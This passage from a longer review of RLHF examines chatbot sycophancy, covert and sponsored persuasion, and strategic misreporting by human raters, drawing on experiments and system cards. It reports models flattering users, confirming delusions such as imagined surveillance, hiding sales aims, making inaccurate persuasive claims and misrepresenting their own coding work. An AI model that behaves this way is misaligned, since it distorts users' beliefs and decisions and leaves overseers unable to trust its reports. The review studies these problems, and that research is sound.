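Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. For a given prompt, the penalty is

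λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

In the example where agreeing has an advantage of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as the base model did. When agreeing has a disadvantage, training already reduces agreement, so the penalty is zero.

The penalised model never agrees with a false belief more often than the base model does. The paper also proves that, of all policies that meet this condition, the penalised model is the closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. Since the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, training still favours clearer or better-written answers, both among agreeing answers and among the rest. The guarantee doesn't cover sycophancy present before RLHF, so the model in the example still endorses the false belief 30% of the time.

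Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation at scale and might not work for new prompts. The paper therefore proposes a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. Suppose agreeing has an advantage of 0.5 on half the prompts and a disadvantage of 0.5 on the other half. A penalty of about 0.1 brings the average agreement rate back to 30%, but the model still agrees 49% of the time on the first half and 11% on the second, so users with the first kind of misconception get little protection.

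Both versions require the developer to know which messages contain false beliefs and to detect agreement reliably. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one by leaving out inconvenient facts. If the detector misses such answers, training will make them more common. Penalising all agreement would remove the need to judge what is true, but it would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Where the truth is easy to establish, the developer could simply reward correct answers, so the penalty is most needed where false beliefs are hard to identify. Much of what GPT-4o did wrong, such as encouraging anger, did not involve a factual error.

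Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Shapira and colleagues think a developer with a good detector can reduce sycophancy fairly easily, but that it is still unclear how much of RLHF's benefit their own smaller correction would preserve.

### Sycophancy in current models

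Developers now train against sycophancy directly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, describes a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how tag questions affect sycophancy in 106 language models. On Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, GPT-4o has a sycophancy score of 14.5, while the standard version of GPT-5 scores 5.2 (64% lower) and the reasoning version scores 4 (72% lower).

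In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests responses that are too critical or discouraging, a fault that penalizing all agreement would also encourage. Earlier, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Each company uses its own tests, so these figures cannot be used to compare sycophancy between companies' models.

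OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for related behaviour. In long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult, Astra complied with OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to elicit deception, Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as Sol. These are useful improvements, but a model that reports its own work truthfully can still approve a user's bad plan.

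Independent tests show why a low score on a simple test is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) applied three kinds of sycophancy probe to four models, with and without a new prompting method. The sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of the 24 combinations, and the researchers concluded that the probes had become too easy. They also tried ten prompts from ELEPHANT's collection of forum posts whose writers had been judged by other readers to be in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing in five of the ten with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and in none with the new method. Ten prompts is a very small sample, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also graded the answers, including its own.

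Other researchers are testing longer interactions. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy under pressure over many turns. A 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that personalisation over repeated sessions can intensify social sycophancy, which is consistent with what OpenAI noticed about memory. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation would not detect this effect.

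It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses thumbs ratings as a reward. OpenAI did not promise to stop in either of its 2025 notes, but said it would change how it collects and uses feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The training chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card does not list the reward signals. The card does say that OpenAI also uses feedback for testing, by taking conversations that users have flagged for factual errors and checking whether a new model repeats the errors. Feedback used only to find test questions does not reward a model for flattery.

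Rewarding long-term satisfaction would penalize flattery that users later regret. But it would also lengthen the horizon, and a longer horizon made converting Bob worthwhile.

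## Experiments on people who talk to agreeable chatbots

Sycophancy tests examine a chatbot's answers, but not their effect on readers. To measure that effect, researchers have assigned volunteers to chatbots that either agreed with them or did not. After one conversation about a quarrel, people whose chatbot had agreed with them were surer that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose chatbot had criticised them. They also rated their chatbot higher, so training on these ratings would reward the behaviour that had changed their judgement. There is much less evidence that such changes last.

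### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in the journal *Science*, compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models included GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which have newer successors. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

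- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a reply from a professional columnist or a popular comment on the website Reddit
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong (in all 2,000 cases, the forum's verdict was yes)
- 6,560 statements in which someone mentions a potentially harmful action, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

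The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit quarrels, where the human rate was zero by design. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, for which there was no human comparison.

In the study, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of their answers to the advice requests. The models averaged 87%, with individual rates from 77% to 94%, according to a preprint with the same title as the article, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The gap is about 48 percentage points. The article's headline figure, repeated by the technology news site The Decoder, is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which read literally would put the models at only about 58%. The article doesn't explain the 49, but it may be the average gap across the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47 points), which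 is 48.7.

Cheng and colleagues based these rates only on answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action, which excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests and about two thirds of the human ones. Among all answers, about 12% of those from people and 39% of those from GPT-5 explicitly approved, while two of the smaller models approved about as rarely as people did. The human answers may also be unusually blunt, since most came from strangers on Reddit.

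### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and read a single reply. In one dilemma, a man staying with his brother at Christmas tells their parents that his wife is pregnant. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out. The agreeable reply said that sharing joyful news is natural and that he had been considerate. The other reply said he was in the wrong and his timing had been insensitive.

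In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while remaining polite and empathic. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, the models endorsed the users' actions almost as often as the agreeable version did.

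The table compares people who got agreeable answers with people who got critical ones. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Certainty of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
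| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label made a significant difference to these two outcomes. The effects may have occurred because the agreeable chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

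The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared the agreeable chatbot with a critical one rather than a balanced one, so they cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. In the live chat, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and about 4.2 after the critical one. If they would have answered 4.7 without any chatbot, agreement and criticism each moved them by half a point, but if they would have answered 5.2, criticism caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral answers as implicit approval.

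Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They built a neutral chatbot by having a language model remove validating phrases from GPT-4o's answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be correct. But the null result makes it more likely that criticism produced part of the difference in the table.

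*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default answers made them more confident but brought them no closer to finding the rule.

All these experiments measured judgements about one problem, shortly after the conversation. Someone who becomes surer that she was right in a family quarrel may still value her family as much as before. Participants also only stated how willing they were to apologise, and nobody checked whether they later made peace with the people they had quarrelled with. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

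### Users prefer the chatbot that agrees

Participants in the live chat trusted the agreeable chatbot more than the critical one, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore get a chatbot that made its users surer of themselves and less willing to make amends.

When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less and rated it lower than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Ratings can therefore be a poor measure of how much a reply influences people, even when the raters are sceptical.

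People can recognise flattery when researchers ask them to look for it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, similar shares of people spontaneously described the agreeable chatbot (7%) and the critical one (8%) as objective or unbiased. If manipulation must be covert, the same flattering answer might manipulate a user who doesn't notice the flattery but not one who does.

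Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and to pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

If the other two chatbots split the remaining choices equally, people would have preferred the agreeable chatbot to either alternative by 2.4 to 1, a reward gap of about 0.88 under the Bradley-Terry model. If a base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, training on this gap with β = 2 would raise agreement to about 71%. This is only an illustration, because participants were choosing a companion for a personal conversation, and developers also train on other signals.

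### Disempowerment in real conversations

The volunteers in these experiments talked to chatbots with assigned opinions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, although she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position. The second case comes closest to what other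 researchers call preference manipulation.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from none to severe for each of the three kinds. For example, the potential for distorting beliefs is severe if the chatbot confirms a user's delusion, and the potential for distorting value judgements is severe if the user systematically hands over moral decisions to it. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of those human graders gave.

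Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind varied by topic, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had already happened, such as regret or action on a false belief. Signs involving beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, signs involving actions in 0.018%, and signs involving value judgements in none. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000 conversations. More users are probably affected than these signs indicate, because someone who has taken on a chatbot's values has no obvious reason to complain.

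Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. Users usually asked for confirmation and then built on it. In some conversations, Claude treated coincidences as proof that a user was under surveillance, and the user's story became more elaborate with each confirmation.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, earned a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where disempowerment seemed to have happened, users who had adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs-up than average. Those who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer, and their conversations often contained expressions of regret. Training on thumbs ratings would therefore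 discourage harm only when users notice it, and would otherwise encourage it.

This is evidence from real users, but it doesn't show that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister may give it a thumbs-up because the message is good. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

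Developers can correct for such ratings by training on other judgements as well. Sharma and colleagues tested whether they do, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, and used the reward model for best-of-N selection among 32 answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each prompt. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model was therefore a better guide than the thumbs ratings appear to be, but it did not steer the chatbot away from such answers. The prompts were artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

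### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the effects of agreement build up. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the agreeable group than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. The agreeable group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both effects are small. A typical member of the agreeable group would be more satisfied with their social interactions than about 42% of the neutral group. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as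 an exploratory measure, so that result needs confirmation more than their main outcomes do.

Most other comparisons with the neutral chatbot found no clear effect. The agreeable chatbot did not measurably change how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or their intellectual humility. It also did not make them more likely to consider themselves better than average. Emotional well-being did not differ among the three chatbot groups, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite other studies of similar length with the same result.

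Of the findings in these studies, the weaker preference for advice from friends and family comes closest to a preference shift. The change was not necessarily bad, since some people may have had nobody suitable to ask. It could also reinforce itself, because turning to an agreeable chatbot more often gives people more chances to rate it highly and leaves their friends fewer chances to disagree with them.

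The shift appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks, but the final survey came as soon as the conversations ended, so it cannot show whether people would return to their old habits after they stopped using the chatbot. Unlike commercial chatbots with memory, this one also had no record of earlier conversations, and its effects might have been larger if it had.

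## How developers shape the preferences their systems satisfy

A chatbot can earn high ratings by changing its users' judgement, even if nobody designed it to. Developers can also influence people's preferences or feedback deliberately, by choosing the raters and how the question is worded, rewarding a model for changing minds, or instructing a finished chatbot to favour a product or an opinion. Experiments show that several of these methods work, at least briefly. There is much less evidence that companies use them to change what people want.

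### Who gives the feedback

Before training, a developer decides who will rate the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a screening process that tested whether candidates could identify offensive content, compare answers consistently and write sensitive replies. Raters were instructed to score each answer from 1 to 7 and mark any violent or sexual content. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it also measured how often candidates agreed with its own researchers. Besides excluding careless raters, such tests can exclude careful ones who disagree with the developer.

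Suppose that 100 people apply to rate advice about savings, and that 60 of them prefer the investment fund to the deposit account. The developer's researchers also prefer the fund. Their screening test admits 90% of the applicants who share this view and 45% of the others, which leaves 54 raters who prefer the fund and 18 who prefer the account. Screening has raised the share who prefer the fund from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind or misreported anything. If the base model recommends each option equally often, training with β = 2 makes it recommend the fund 90% of the time, compared with 69% if the developer had hired all 100 applicants.

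Raters also have to interpret their instructions. Buyl and colleagues, cited in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), found that raters have substantial discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often apply them differently. More detailed instructions, or the rules of conduct that some companies publish for their models, can reduce this variation, but the feedback then reflects the instructions more and the raters' own preferences less.

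### Training raters to fit the algorithm

Any algorithm that learns from choices has to assume something about how people choose. Most versions of RLHF for longer tasks, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total, called the *partial return*. Another model assumes that people choose the clip with the lower *regret*, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible.

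The two models can rank the same pair of clips differently. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game, a van loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. In one clip, it collects two coins in three moves but ends up six moves away. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the destination and collects no coins. The first clip has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −3. But if there are no more coins on the way, the van can finish with at most 43 points after the first clip and 45 after the second, so the second has the lower regret.

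Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could make people's choices fit the partial return model or the regret model. They taught participants how the game was scored, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. In one experiment, some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret. In another, some learned to calculate one of the two and practised choosing by it, with corrections. A third experiment changed only the question participants were asked. The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted correctly in a control group and in the group that the researchers had influenced towards that model.

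| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by ten points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage a third model instead significantly increased agreement with regret. The trained groups also answered a leading question, such as which path had "the highest score so far", so their results combine the effects of training and wording. Most groups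 had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the figures considerably.

The argument for such interventions is that if raters choose by one rule and the algorithm assumes another, it will learn the wrong reward function even from honest and attentive people. Teaching raters a simple rule may also be easier than building an algorithm around the complicated way they naturally choose. The researchers knew the true reward in this game, so they could check the results. With most of the interventions, the learned reward functions more often produced near-optimal driving. Training people to use partial return was an exception. Their choices fitted the model much better, but the learned reward functions performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from partial returns.

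The argument against training people to follow a preference model is that the data then reflect the developer's assumptions about people. In every control group in the table, people's choices fitted regret better than partial return, although partial return is the more common assumption. People trained to use partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. A developer who saw the improved fit might conclude that the model described people well, when the training had made them follow it.

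Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This claim is easy to accept in a game where the researchers assign the scoring, but with real preferences there is no known reward to check against. Raters trained to judge financial advice by its average return would give more consistent answers, but those answers would no longer show how much the raters valued safety.

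The researchers also discarded data from participants who misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive, which removed 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. Such filtering is reasonable when the rules are fixed and a wrong answer is easy to recognise. A developer who applied similar filters to moral or political questions could remove people for having unusual views.

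### Rewarding a model for changing minds

During training, a developer also decides what the reward measures, as OpenAI did when it weighted its reward signals for GPT-4o. The reward can even measure how much a person's opinion changes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested such a reward as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again.

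The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. The chatbot then used best-of-N selection, writing at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one with the highest predicted effect.

Using a reward model to select replies increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for two open models from the Llama family. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained for public use. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so there was less to select from. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations did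 not make them significantly more persuasive.

Developers' ordinary training decisions can matter more than this deliberate optimisation. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were similar in size. The March version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to show whether persuasion was a goal or a side effect.

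Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, true or not. Selecting for persuasion reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open models. But the false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A reward for changing minds, like a reward for approval, therefore doesn't depend on whether an argument gives a good reason.

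A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with people who had strong incentives to win. The models had no special training for persuasion, only an instruction to persuade by giving information. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had prepared for about eight hours on issues they had chosen.

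| Human persuaders | Number | Change of opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. These limits reduced checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

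The effect extended to real donations. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had discussed a neutral topic. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence.

Most of the changes produced by a single conversation faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. Nobody has tested what happens when a chatbot used every day argues consistently for the same side. The political changes also may not be changes in preference, since someone may support a policy because she has learned something about its effects.

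### Sponsored answers

An instruction is enough to make a model persuasive, so whoever writes a chatbot's system prompt can steer its users without retraining the model. Advertising gives companies a reason to do so. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the advertisements reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks.

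Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed companies' official documents as of May 2026 and found that the main systems in use keep advertisements visibly separate from the chatbot's answers. OpenAI states that ChatGPT's advertisements appear below its responses, are clearly labelled and do not influence the answers. Microsoft also places them below Copilot's answers, while Google may place them above, below or within its AI summaries. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements elsewhere on its platforms. Anthropic says Claude will stay free of advertising. An outsider cannot confirm from the companies' own descriptions that no commercial instruction affects an answer.

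An experiment shows what might happen if companies dropped this separation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average these were no better or worse than the rest. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The detection figure below is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

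| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

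The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, so disclosure may be a weak remedy. Concealment made the chatbot harder to detect but less effective, and the concealed chatbot was the least successful of the three persuaders in the experiment. If covertness is what makes influence manipulative, it was also the most manipulative chatbot tested.

Participants could then exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had followed a sales pitch seemed to value their choice about as much as the others did. A developer that measured satisfaction this way would have seen no problem. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the change was not significant.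 Some people therefore objected to the influence once they knew about it, but most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that people do not necessarily benefit from the products they choose. Real advertisers would also not be a random fifth of sellers. Companies might have the most reason to promote overpriced products, in which case the same rate of persuasion would do more harm. On the other hand, people might resist more when choosing a mortgage than when choosing a book, which is cheap and a matter of taste. Users who suspect steering also have an easy defence. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

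### Opinionated assistants and slower influence

Developers can promote opinions the same way they promote products. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The incident shows that one instruction can change what a widely used chatbot tells the public, but it does not show that the replies changed anyone's views. Users noticed these replies quickly because they were so out of place, but a slight bias in answers to political questions would be much harder to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views.

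Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence: mentioning a product, framing a subject favourably, directing what the user does next, and shaping her preferences over the long term. They measure influence by how much more likely a product is to be recommended or chosen with the intervention than without it. In the book experiment, persuasion raised this likelihood by 34 percentage points compared with a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first. Long-term influence is harder to measure because a researcher would need to know what the user would otherwise have come to want. Qiu and Mei describe the evidence for the deeper forms of influence as fragmentary and say that systems in public use concentrate on mentioning products.

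There are still reasons to expect defaults to have lasting effects. Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to prefer activities that are easier for them, and that behaviour often comes before the preference it seems to express. If an assistant always opens the same shop and needs three extra steps to open another, customers might therefore come to prefer that shop. The company could then truthfully say it was giving people what they wanted. This mechanism is plausible, but neither the book experiment nor the persuasion studies tested it.

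### The limit in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets a legal limit on this kind of influence. Franklin and colleagues discussed the 2021 draft, which banned subliminal techniques that distorted behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. They saw it as recognising that people care about how their preferences change. The final version also covers other manipulative techniques, but requires the harm to be significant. It prohibits an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

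1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to her, to another person or to a group.

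A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. According to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, all the conditions must be met for the prohibition to apply, and the harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

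The chatbot that hid its sales pitch would probably meet the first condition and perhaps the next two. But an unwanted e-book is hardly a significant harm, so Article 5 would probably permit the chatbot. The same system could be illegal if it sold unsuitable loans. According to the Act's preamble, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a company can break the rule without intending the harm. Choosing and training raters would normally fall outside Article 5, since a developer can do both openly and without harming anyone.

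Slow preference shifts are harder to classify. The preamble refers to harms that accumulate over time, so gradual effects are not exempt. However, the third condition compares a person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made, which requires the same disputed baseline as the formal definitions of influence. The second condition may be even harder to meet. Someone who has gradually acquired a taste for gambling may place a bet knowing the odds. If the system never deceived her and only made gambling familiar and easy, a regulator would struggle to show that it had impaired her ability to make an informed decision, even if it had changed what she wanted.

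## Raters who misreport their preferences

Raters, like developers, can steer a system on purpose. A rater who knows that her feedback will be pooled with other people's may gain by exaggerating or lying about what she wants. Economists have studied the same problem in voting and auctions for decades, and researchers are now adapting their remedies to RLHF. Most of these remedies reward honesty or limit what a liar can achieve, and all of them have drawbacks.

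### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose five raters want an answer to have 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 paragraphs. The developer asks each of them for a number and uses the mean, which is 5 if they all answer truthfully. The rater who wants 8 would do better to report 23, because that raises the mean to 8.

If the developer uses the median (the middle report), the result is 5 whether the rater reports his true preference of 8 or exaggerates to 23. He can change the result only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 8. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) calls such rules "uncompromising", because nobody can pull the result their way by taking an extreme position.

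Chatbot raters usually choose between answers instead of giving numbers, but they can still gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF in effect runs a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose five raters compare every pair among four answers. Three rank A first and B second, two rank B first and A second, and all five put C and D last. A wins 13 comparisons and B wins 12. If one of the raters who prefer B claims to prefer C and D to A, A wins only 11 comparisons and B gets the highest score.

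Most known examples of misreporting come from work other than rating chatbots. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. It also cites workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who lied in screening questions to get better-paid work. How often chatbot raters misreport their preferences is unknown.

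### Answers with many features

A method of combining feedback is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Setting an answer's length to the median of the lengths raters say they prefer is strategyproof if each rater has one ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length.

Answers also differ in features such as tone, detail and caution. A developer could take a separate median for each feature, and Border and Jordan show that a rater can't gain by lying if her wishes about one feature don't depend on the others. If her wishes do depend on each other, she may gain by lying. Suppose three raters are deciding on the number of paragraphs and the number of examples. Two want 8 paragraphs, one with 2 examples and the other with 9. The third wants 5 paragraphs and 5 examples, and cares most about having one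 example in each paragraph. If she is honest, the medians are 8 paragraphs and 5 examples, so at least three paragraphs have no example. If she claims to want 8 examples, she gets 8 of each.

Changing the rule does not solve this in general. Zhou (1991) proves in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* that when a shared decision has more than one dimension, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets her way. The theorem assumes that people may have any continuous and convex preferences, where convex means roughly that someone who likes two options equally likes a blend of them at least as much. It extends the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which establishes the same result for elections that three or more candidates could win and in which voters may rank the candidates in any order.

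A designer can escape these theorems only by assuming that raters' preferences have a simpler form or by accepting a rule that is approximately strategyproof.

### What strategyproof training gives up

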